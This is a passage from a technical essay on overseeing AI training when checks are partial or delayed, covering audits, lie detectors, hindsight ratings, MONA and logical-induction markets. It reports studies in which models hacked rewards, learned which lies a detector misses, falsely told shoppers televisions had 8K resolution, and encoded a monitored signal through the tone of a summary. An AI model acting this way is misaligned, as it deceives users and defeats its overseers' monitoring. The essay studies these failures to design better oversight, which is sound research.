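| 5% | 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 71.4% |

Two other language models judged the wins. Becker's basic model predicts equal deterrence in the last three rows, but the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the variance of the training signal. At a 2% audit rate, the most negative advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined answers dominated each update.

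Nearly all the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, so the figure per tenfold increase does not represent a steady rate of improvement. Frequent audits also bring more gold rewards into training, which could help even without fines. In a control at 5% that substituted the gold reward but imposed no fine, the win rate rose 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points with fines. There was no such control at 20%, where the substitution would matter more. The gold reward was only a pair of models, which agreed with each of the two judges on about 86% of the test answer pairs.

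### Random and targeted checks

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing which answers to audit. A second reward model, built from a different family of models, scored each answer, and the overseer audited those that the first proxy rated much higher than the second did. This gave the best win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%. But as the model changed, the two proxies' scores diverged more often, so the overseer audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Compared with no audits, targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, and random audits at 5% raised it by 0.28. Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones. But random audits at 20% were much less efficient than either, with a lower win rate than targeted audits despite using 2.4 times as many.

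In Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, by contrast, random checks hardly worked at all. Most of the disagreement comes from the penalties. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks with advantage A, and the overseer checks the group with probability p and applies the reflected penalty, the average advantage of each hack is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A.

This is negative only if p is above one half. When p is one third, a third of the original push toward hacking remains, so hacks keep spreading. The deterrence condition gives the same threshold, because under the reflected penalty a caught hack loses exactly as much as an uncaught one gains. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as audits became rarer, so their random audits at 5% carried as large an expected penalty as those at 20%. When Li and colleagues scaled up the corrections for random checks in the same way and avoided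 the normalisation problem, random checks also brought hacking close to zero, though they reduced accuracy in one of the two settings.

The two targeting rules also select different things. Low-pass-first checking selects the groups where training would most strongly reinforce a hack. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a hack, against 44% to 46% of checks on random groups. Wang and colleagues' rule selects suspicious answers, but it may well miss a confident invention, because two proxies that cannot verify facts can agree about it. Their task probably also offers a less clear target, since a chatbot can gain undeserved reward through formatting, length, invented details and many other small habits, while a LeetCode hack is a single trick that a program can identify with certainty.

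If the rule for targeting audits is fixed, the model can also learn to avoid them. Tax economists look for *bunching*, an unusual number of taxpayers reporting incomes just below a threshold, and Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their training data. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the evidence that the model learned to avoid audits is weak. The model certainly did not avoid audits on a large scale, since the audit rate went up.

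### Why the cheap check cannot replace the audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, an overseer cannot replace full checks by studying the training run more closely, for instance by looking for sudden jumps in reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on automatic checks.) The same quick check could be used in two worlds, one where every answer that passes is correct and one where some passing answers are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both, so training goes the same way and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and parameters. An alarm based only on this record must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

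Two further results follow from the same idea. An overseer who knows that some passing answers are wrong still cannot be sure which ones. And no change to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers, because hacks and correct answers could swap places without changing the record. These results rule out only guarantees, and only for an overseer who has no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who reads the code and notices a home-made test function is using outside information, and an audit also provides it.

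Moya and colleagues proposed *projected audit correction*, a method for using audits in training. At any moment in training, one direction of change in the model's parameters most quickly raises the share of answers that pass the routine check. Another lowers the probability of the hacks (wrong answers that pass) that audits have exposed. Following the second direction unmodified may also suppress correct answers, because they share features with the hacks. The method therefore removes from the second direction any part that lies along the first. A small step in the remaining direction leaves the overall pass rate unchanged, and since every passing answer is either correct or a hack, any probability the hacks lose goes to correct answers. The proof assumes that the routine check never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every hack the model might produce. The correction must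 also be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the routine check's rewards.

One experiment trained a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A partial check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Ordinary GRPO produced a model that passed the partial check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. With the projected correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every passing answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

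The method has not worked well in new settings so far. When Li and colleagues tried the original version on the 3-billion-parameter model in Countdown-Code, it ruined the model within one step. They therefore adapted the method to their optimiser, which meant giving up its guarantees. In their one run with the adapted version, hacking rose to 65%.

### Letting a model choose what to check

An auditor that learns alongside the maker could in principle keep up with new tricks. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together, both starting from a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could then write one test that it expected the program to fail. A controller switched among eight sets of rewards during training. They count any wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination.

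On held-out problems, hallucinations fell from 61.9% of answers to 28.6%. That is 52% lower than the best of the runs with fixed rewards or with the solver alone, which ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75%, 32% lower than the 84% of a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But the controller's model declined to answer more often, and on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward model. A solver trained alone with a positive reward for declining declined to answer almost every problem.

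The experiment ran each method only once. It also ran the real tests on every program in training, so it is evidence about how to set rewards for a solver and an auditor, but not about how few full checks they need.

Developers can also use the model's internal activations to choose which answers to check more carefully. In Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), the developer trains a simple classifier on these activations, using a small set of answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. Answers that the classifier flags as suspicious go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who can be fooled. The developer uses both labellers' preferences to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model.

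Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, introduced the method and pointed out that a model still scores highest by lying when the detector misses the lie. They simulated the labellers with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Compared with the truth, a lie therefore gains 1 if it is missed and loses 2 if it is caught, so by the deterrence condition it would be enough to catch one lie in three. In the experiments, however, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models with up to 8 billion parameters that deceived users in over 85% of their answers. The condition fails here because GRPO tries many answers and reinforces the kinds that get through, so the model learns which lies the detector misses. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught over 90%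 of lies, or when training strongly penalised drifting away from an honest starting model.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the largest. Part of this decline is unrelated to the detector, because the larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. However, the larger models' reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies more thoroughly. Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend. The labellers were again simulated, every comparison paired a truthful answer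 with a deceptive one, and the lies always contradicted something in the prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that lie detectors can raise many false alarms when their training data differs from the task's. At a setting that catches 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. In the worst case, the trusted labeller would have to review about two thirds of the honest answers, which would eliminate most of the reduction in review work. A detector trained on text by other models can also raise many false alarms when the developer applies it to the model's own writing. At its most sensitive settings, such a detector flagged more than half of the honest answers from a Llama model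 with 8 billion parameters.

One variant drops the trusted labeller once the detector exists and gives every flagged answer a negative reward. It left about as much undetected deception as the full method, even in a test where the detector flagged up to half of the honest answers. However, every false alarm penalises an honest answer, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

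## Can a model be trained on verdicts that arrive later?

A spot check produces a verdict as soon as someone completes it, but only later events can show whether a forecast, an investment plan or a course of treatment was good.

Reinforcement learning can already handle short delays between a model's actions and its score. A coding agent may take 500 steps before a set of tests gives the whole attempt a single score, but this takes minutes or hours, and the developer can keep the model unchanged until the score arrives. A verdict that depends on real-world outcomes may take three years, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

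To train a model on verdicts that arrive later, the developer records each output and the information the model had when writing it, waits for the outcome, scores the output against the outcome, and uses the score to update the model.

### What the wait costs

The number of claims waiting for a verdict is the number the model makes per day multiplied by the delay in days. For a model that makes 1,000 claims a day:

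| Delay | Claims outstanding | Rounds of trial and correction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | 8,760 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 52 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 4 |
| 20 years | 7.3 million | 0.05 |

If a model makes 1,000 claims a day and each verdict takes 90 days, 1,000 verdicts still arrive every day after the first 90 days. But they are about claims the model made three months earlier, so developers can change the model, see the result and change it again only four times a year. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a forecasting model in 33 updates. If they had waited 30 days for fresh verdicts before each update, the run would have taken 2.7 years.

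By the time a verdict arrives, the current model may rarely write answers like the one that was judged. Training algorithms can correct for this by comparing how probable the old answer is under the new and old models. But in an answer of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), a 1% rise in the probability of each token makes the whole answer about 21,000 times as probable. Common algorithms therefore cap the correction for each token, and tokens whose probability has moved too far may contribute nothing to the update.

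It is also hard to tell which decision deserves credit or blame. If a company follows an AI's forty-page strategy and fails, the cause could be one bad assumption, poor execution or a recession. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of this problem. Its forecasting agent returned to the same question on several dates, and one variant kept a notebook between dates. Each forecast was rewarded only for its own score, so writing a useful note earned no reward for improving a forecast weeks later. The variant with the notebook did slightly worse than the one without, and Ye and colleagues suggest this lack of reward as a likely reason.

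Forecasts avoid some of these problems. If the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast, the developer can use it to score any answer to the question, including one that a newer model writes after the event. The developer only has to store the question and the evidence. With business plans, the developer can use the outcome to score only the plan that somebody carried out.

### Learning from events that have already happened

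Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on past events whose outcomes are already known. *OpenForecaster*, a post about one such project, points out that anything that happened after a model's existing training data ends is still the future for the model.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used two models with access to different information. The predictor, the model being trained, reads news from before a cutoff date and gives the probability of an event. The resolver, a separate model that is never trained, reads later news and determines whether the event happened, without seeing the prediction. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 70% scores −0.36, while giving it 0.1%, the lowest the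 system allows, scores −6.9.

They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions generated automatically from news. The model wrote four answers to each question, and they scored all four against the same outcome. They then tested it on 500 similar questions from a later period and 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It also gives the calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. Lower is better for both, and answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

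| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, news questions | Calibration error, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Before training, the model did barely better than answering 50% every time. Afterwards it beat a model seven times its size. This comparison leaves out human forecasters, but a 2025 paper from the same company includes them through the prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 for its best model on 1,265 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151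 for the market prices.

Later projects let the model search for its own evidence. After training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, Afifi and colleagues' model scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of the 0.256 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model that cost about twenty times as much to run. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Market prices scored 0.189 on the same questions. The best forecasting systems are much stronger. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, they are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters, mostly by giving well-chosen information to general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting.

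One event can also provide several training tasks. Ye and colleagues trained their agent to forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, which made 3,965 tasks. On test questions with several possible outcomes, where the Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 2, training on one date per event lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

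A proper scoring rule can still fail if the training algorithm distorts the rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the answers in a group state 0.7 while the other half state 1. Under the quadratic rule, the overconfident answers score 1 against 0.91 if the event happens, and 0 against 0.51 if it doesn't. When GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, the overconfident answers' small gain and large loss become advantages of +1 and −1. Because they score higher 70% of the time, their average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours them. Without the division, their average advantage is −0.045, and training favours the answers that state 0.7.

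This happened in the 2025 project, where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale after ordinary GRPO. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share was 7.9%, though some answers then lapsed into gibberish. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top-rated outcome was right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the damage.

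### When the answer leaks into the past

Replay works only if the model cannot find out what happened. A remembered result earns the same reward as a good forecast, so a leak trains the model to find answers instead of predicting them.

The model's own memory is one source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats any question that resolved before the model's training cutoff as suspect, because the model may recall the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable and that only the release date is a safe limit. *Future-as-Label* has a weakness by that standard, because Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, after nearly all the training events. But the untrained model scored close to chance even though it could have had the same memories, so recall probably explains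 little of the improvement.

Web search is a worse problem. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 past questions and restricted results to pages from before each question opened. At least one page still revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with leaks, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most (lower is better).

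Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the test date of 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Training questions can also reveal each other's answers, as when a question about who won an election comes before one about the winning party's primary. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes.

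Afifi and colleagues block known betting sites, filter pages by date and have another language model inspect each result. Ye and colleagues avoid live search and use a fixed collection of dated news articles. Neither approach helps with questions that no one has answered yet. To replay a twenty-year test of an alloy, a developer would need the evidence available twenty years ago and a model with no knowledge of anything that happened since. A newly invented alloy has no completed test to replay.

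### Training a predictor of the verdict

When replay is impossible, the developer can train a second model to predict the eventual verdict and use its prediction as the reward. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, described this method in the Arbital essay *Efficient feedback*. His example is a system that learns to answer questions from human ratings. Because its answers change as it learns, people have to keep supplying new ratings. He proposes training an evaluator to predict the ratings and using it to train the answering system, while both continue to learn. He also suggests focusing human ratings on the most informative answers.

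Christiano calls the general problem *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The model receives its true reward on only some attempts but has to learn to do well on all of them. If a verdict costs ten times as much as an output, getting one for every output multiplies the total cost by 11, while getting one for every tenth output only doubles it. The same method works for slow verdicts. The predictor supplies a reward today and learns from each outcome as it arrives.

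Predictors are easiest to train when the true answers for the training examples take little effort to obtain. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict how fast a program would run on a graphics chip, using real measurements as the answers. All the training examples were programs that had run successfully, so a model rewarded by this predictor for writing fast programs would still need a separate test for programs that fail. Predicting the success of research ideas is harder. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a predictor trained with reinforcement learning alone hacked its reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so it first needed training on examples of complete reasoning.

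A maker that trains against a predictor for long enough finds outputs that the predictor overrates. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on this pattern. As a model trains against a learned reward, its quality by a more trusted standard rises, peaks and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. Slow verdicts make this harder to catch. If verdicts take 90 days, a maker that produces 1,000 outputs a day could use a new trick 90,000 times before the first bad result reaches the predictor. Random audits would reveal the trick sooner, but only where a full check can be done before the outcome is known.

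### Asking for the rating after the outcome

People who rate an AI's advice are also predicting a verdict, because they have to guess how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on these ratings rewards the AI for making people too optimistic. In its main test, a shopping chatbot could see product details that the customer could not. When it was trained to earn high ratings at the end of the conversation, it learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. Its ratings rose, but customers made worse purchases.

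Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating with little real waiting. A simulated customer makes a decision, another model simulates the result, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that. The simulation of the product does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so lying about the resolution no longer improves the expected rating.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in both ways. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price:

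| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers could not tell the chatbots apart until they learned the outcome. But outcomes were easy to supply here because a table listed every product's true features. For a strategy or a new medicine, the simulator's predictions of the outcome would themselves be uncertain. Shoppers also learned nothing further if they didn't buy, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could still receive a good rating.

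### Rewards for changing the outcome

When a maker's reward depends on what happens later, it can gain by affecting what happens. Suppose an AI publishes the probability p that a bank will fail, and customers who read a high figure withdraw their money, so that the real chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The expected payment under the quadratic rule is then

0.9 − 0.6p + 0.6p².

The only honest forecast is 0.5, the one value at which the stated probability equals the real one. It scores 0.75, the lowest of any forecast. Predicting certain failure or certain survival scores 0.90, because either prediction makes the outcome easier to predict. The scoring rule is proper only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Replay guarantees this during training, since no answer can change the past, but the problem returns if a developer trains a deployed model on live outcomes.

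The model that made a claim can also influence whoever judges the outcome. An AI adviser whose reward depends on a client's satisfaction next year can increase that reward by controlling what the client sees in the meantime or by discouraging an independent review.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding only what an overseer can foresee. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step of a task with all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits a step only with its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval. To give approval, the overseer judges how much the step should help later, without observing what it leads to. Preparing a trick for later therefore earns nothing unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

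In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A rater rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. MONA used the same rewards for each step. Models trained with MONA received less measured reward, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

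Another experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and to base its decision on the tone. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

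When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on outcomes, using the result of a loan decision made by a second, fixed model, the hidden signal returned. The first model learned to influence the second through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a danger of hindsight feedback in general. Liang and colleagues' simulator does not use the chatbot's claims about a product, but the simulated customer does, so the chatbot can still affect the outcome through the customer's choices.

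MONA's main drawback is that the model cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a mistake until it proved brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that looked good would have discouraged it. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for future, more capable systems rather than those of early 2025.

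The results also depend on the quality of the approval. Heath used a small grid world from the MONA experiments in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. In the original data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA with perfect approval, they never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned predictor, the agent in the best run still never cheated but completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the low figure may be due more to too little training than to a poor predictor.

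An overseer who wants better foresight could base its approval on forecasts from a research team or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring the original problem back. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high final reward and push up the price. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the price was high.

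## How can a slow reasoner settle bets on claims it has not yet checked?

A market can price a claim long before anyone finishes checking it, so an overseer could use the price to reward whoever made the claim early on. The price is useful only if traders profit from getting it right. On an ordinary betting site they collect when the event happens, but a trader who buys a share in a mathematical conjecture may wait decades for a proof.

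In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed a market that works despite the wait for claims to be checked. They wanted to address the fact that probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That statement follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can never be less probable than another that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

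### What an unproved share is worth

In this market, a slow proof search runs in the background. By day n it has released a finite list of theorems, D_n, which includes every earlier day's list. For example, D_n could be every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest imagining mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database, much as Lean's users now do with Mathlib.

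Every mathematical statement φ has a share that is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written P_n(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. The traders are computer programs that use the prices to compute how many shares to buy or sell, and a market maker takes the other side of every trade. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

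We can use *worlds* to value a share before its statement is proved or disproved. A world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems in D_n true. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus 1 dollar for every share in a statement that is true there.

Suppose P is "the first half of this program has a bug" and Q is "the second half has a bug". A trader buys one share in P for 20 cents and one in Q for 30 cents. The proof search then proves "P or Q", without showing which half is at fault:

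| World | Value of the two shares | Profit | Plausible before the proof | Plausible after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | $2 | $1.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Only P true | $1 | $0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Only Q true | $1 | $0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Neither true | $0 | −$0.50 | Yes | No |

The proof raises the minimum value of the pair from 0 to 1 dollar. The trader is now guaranteed a profit of at least 50 cents, although neither share has paid anything. This holds even if nobody ever proves P or Q separately. If the search later proves that P and Q are not both true, the top row is ruled out too and the pair is worth exactly 1 dollar.

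A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day. Suppose a share in 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day is never down by more than $4.50, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. Traders may still make limited profits, or large ones that require unlimited risk.

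### Why such a market exists

The market maker knows the traders' strategies and can choose prices that leave them nothing to gain. For example, suppose a trader's order at price p is to buy 0.7 − p shares, or to sell when that number is negative. The market maker sets the price at 0.7, and the trader does nothing. If a trader buys one share at any price, the market maker charges 1 dollar, so the trader can't profit.

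A trader's order for shares in one statement can depend on the prices of others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adds the number of shares the trader wants to each price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it cannot profit in any world. A computer can search through lists of prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2^−n dollars, so the trader's total gain never exceeds 1 dollar.

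The theorem requires each trader's order to change gradually as the price changes. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and no price would stop it from profiting. With gradual orders, the price ends up so close to 50 cents that traders can't exploit the difference.

The market has to withstand every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many. A computer can list them all, and Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trading firm. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, the firm scales down the trader's orders so that they cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. It then carries out a fraction 2^(−k−b) of those orders. The firm can never lose more than 2 dollars in total, and if any trader in it could gain without limit, so could the firm.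 Because the market maker sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### Prices that move before the proofs arrive

Prices can become accurate long before the full check is finished, which is the most useful consequence for an overseer. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … whose proofs take 1, 10, 100, … days to find. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth theorem on day n, approaches 1 dollar as n grows, however long the proofs take to find.

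Competition between traders produces this result. One possible trader buys a share whenever the day's theorem is priced below 95 cents, waits for the proof, and then looks for another share at such a price. If low prices kept appearing, it would gain at least 5 cents each time without limit, which the criterion rules out. This strategy requires no understanding of the theorems because it relies only on the pattern that statements from this source keep turning out to be true.

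Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan often stated results without proof. As Hardy verified more of them, he had reason to trust later ones that he could not prove. In oversight, the maker of the claims corresponds to Ramanujan and the market to Hardy.

If an AI is right only 90% of the time and no efficient trader can tell its true claims from its false ones, the price of its claims approaches 90 cents, just as the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits that are hard enough to calculate. If a trader discovers that claims relying on a certain shortcut are true only 60% of the time, it can sell shares in them at 90 cents and gain 30 cents per share on average, until the price falls. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the research institute where the theory originated, describes the general result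 that no efficient method can find a bias in the prices on any subsequence of claims whose frequency of truth converges.

Prices also come to reflect relationships between claims. If exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about 3 dollars, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

### Bets that settle late

Late settlement causes the most trouble when many unsettled claims are true or false together. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the claims in a block are true if a remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. Until someone can calculate the digit, 50 cents is the right price for each claim. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 claims were true, and forecasts of 50% look far too low. If the next block of 10,000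 is false, they look far too high. An overseer with 90,000 claims awaiting a verdict may have the same problem if the claims all depend on one untested assumption.

To measure a bias in the prices, give each claim i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which works like the size of a bet on it. The weights may depend on the prices so far, and they must add up to infinity over time. With T_i = 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, the average error after n claims is

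B_n = Σ w_i · (P_i(φ_i) − T_i) / Σ w_i, with both sums running from i = 1 to n.

A *deferral function* f maps each day n to a later day f(n), which a program must be able to calculate in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose the weights are zero except on claims numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program can work out whether each one is true by roughly the time the next comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that B_n then approaches zero, so a trader who always sees the result of one bet before making the next cannot find a lasting bias in the prices.

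They also define a looser condition that allows several bets to be open at once. A set of weights is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

w_n + w_(n+1) + … + w_f(n) ≤ C.

If f(n) is the day on which the claim from day n settles, this limits the total amount staked on unsettled claims. For example, suppose the claim from day n settles on day 2n:

| Stakes | Total from day n to day 2n | Patient? |
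|---|---|---|
| 1 every day | n + 1 | No |
| 1/n on day n | At most 1.5 | Yes |
| 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | At most 2 | Yes |

If every claim instead settles after 90 days, a trader who stakes 1 every day is patient, because the total of its unsettled stakes never exceeds 91. The condition forces traders to slow down only when delays keep growing.

Patient weights give a definition of unpredictability for claims that settle late. Suppose that, for some deferral function f, every f-patient set of weights selects claims that are true with the same long-run frequency p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n) then approaches p. The claims in blocks therefore get a price close to 50 cents, provided the remote digits are hard to predict. The theorem also covers claims whose probabilities differ.

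The restriction on stakes matters because an unsettled share is worth nothing in the worst plausible world. Suppose shares cost 60 cents, 70% of the claims are true, and the claim from day n again settles on day 2n. By day 1,000, a trader who buys one share a day has made about 50 dollars on 500 settled shares and has spent 300 dollars on 500 that are still open. In the worst case, the open shares pay nothing and the trader is down 250 dollars. By day 2,000 it could be down 500. Although every bet is favourable, the trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses have no limit.

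A trader who holds at most one open share at a time avoids this problem, but it makes money very slowly. On average, it has made 1 dollar by day 1,024, when ten of its bets have settled, and 2 dollars by about day 1 million, when twenty have. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind in one of their proofs. It counts a bet as open until a quick test confirms that it has settled. A maker that produces more claims per day doesn't speed up this kind of learning if the same verdict settles them all.

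Traders can also profit before settlement by selling their shares. A trader who buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 70 keeps 30 cents whether the claim proves true or false. Someone who believed Helfgott's theorem about primes in 2013 could have bought shares and sold them once others agreed, without waiting thirteen years for the formal proof. Because traders would profit from endless price swings, the price of every statement must converge.

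The same reasoning links today's price to later ones. If E_n is the market's own expectation on day n, then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)] approaches 0,

so the market does not expect its price to move in a particular direction between now and day f(n). This alone doesn't make the later price trustworthy. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, imagine a reasoner that is 50% sure of a claim now and expects that later it will give the claim probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 50%. A further theorem excludes this possibility. Roughly, if the market learned that its later price would be above p, its present price would rise to at least about p. This gives an overseer some justification for settling a bet at the market's later price when the proof is too far away.

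### From theorems to an AI's claims

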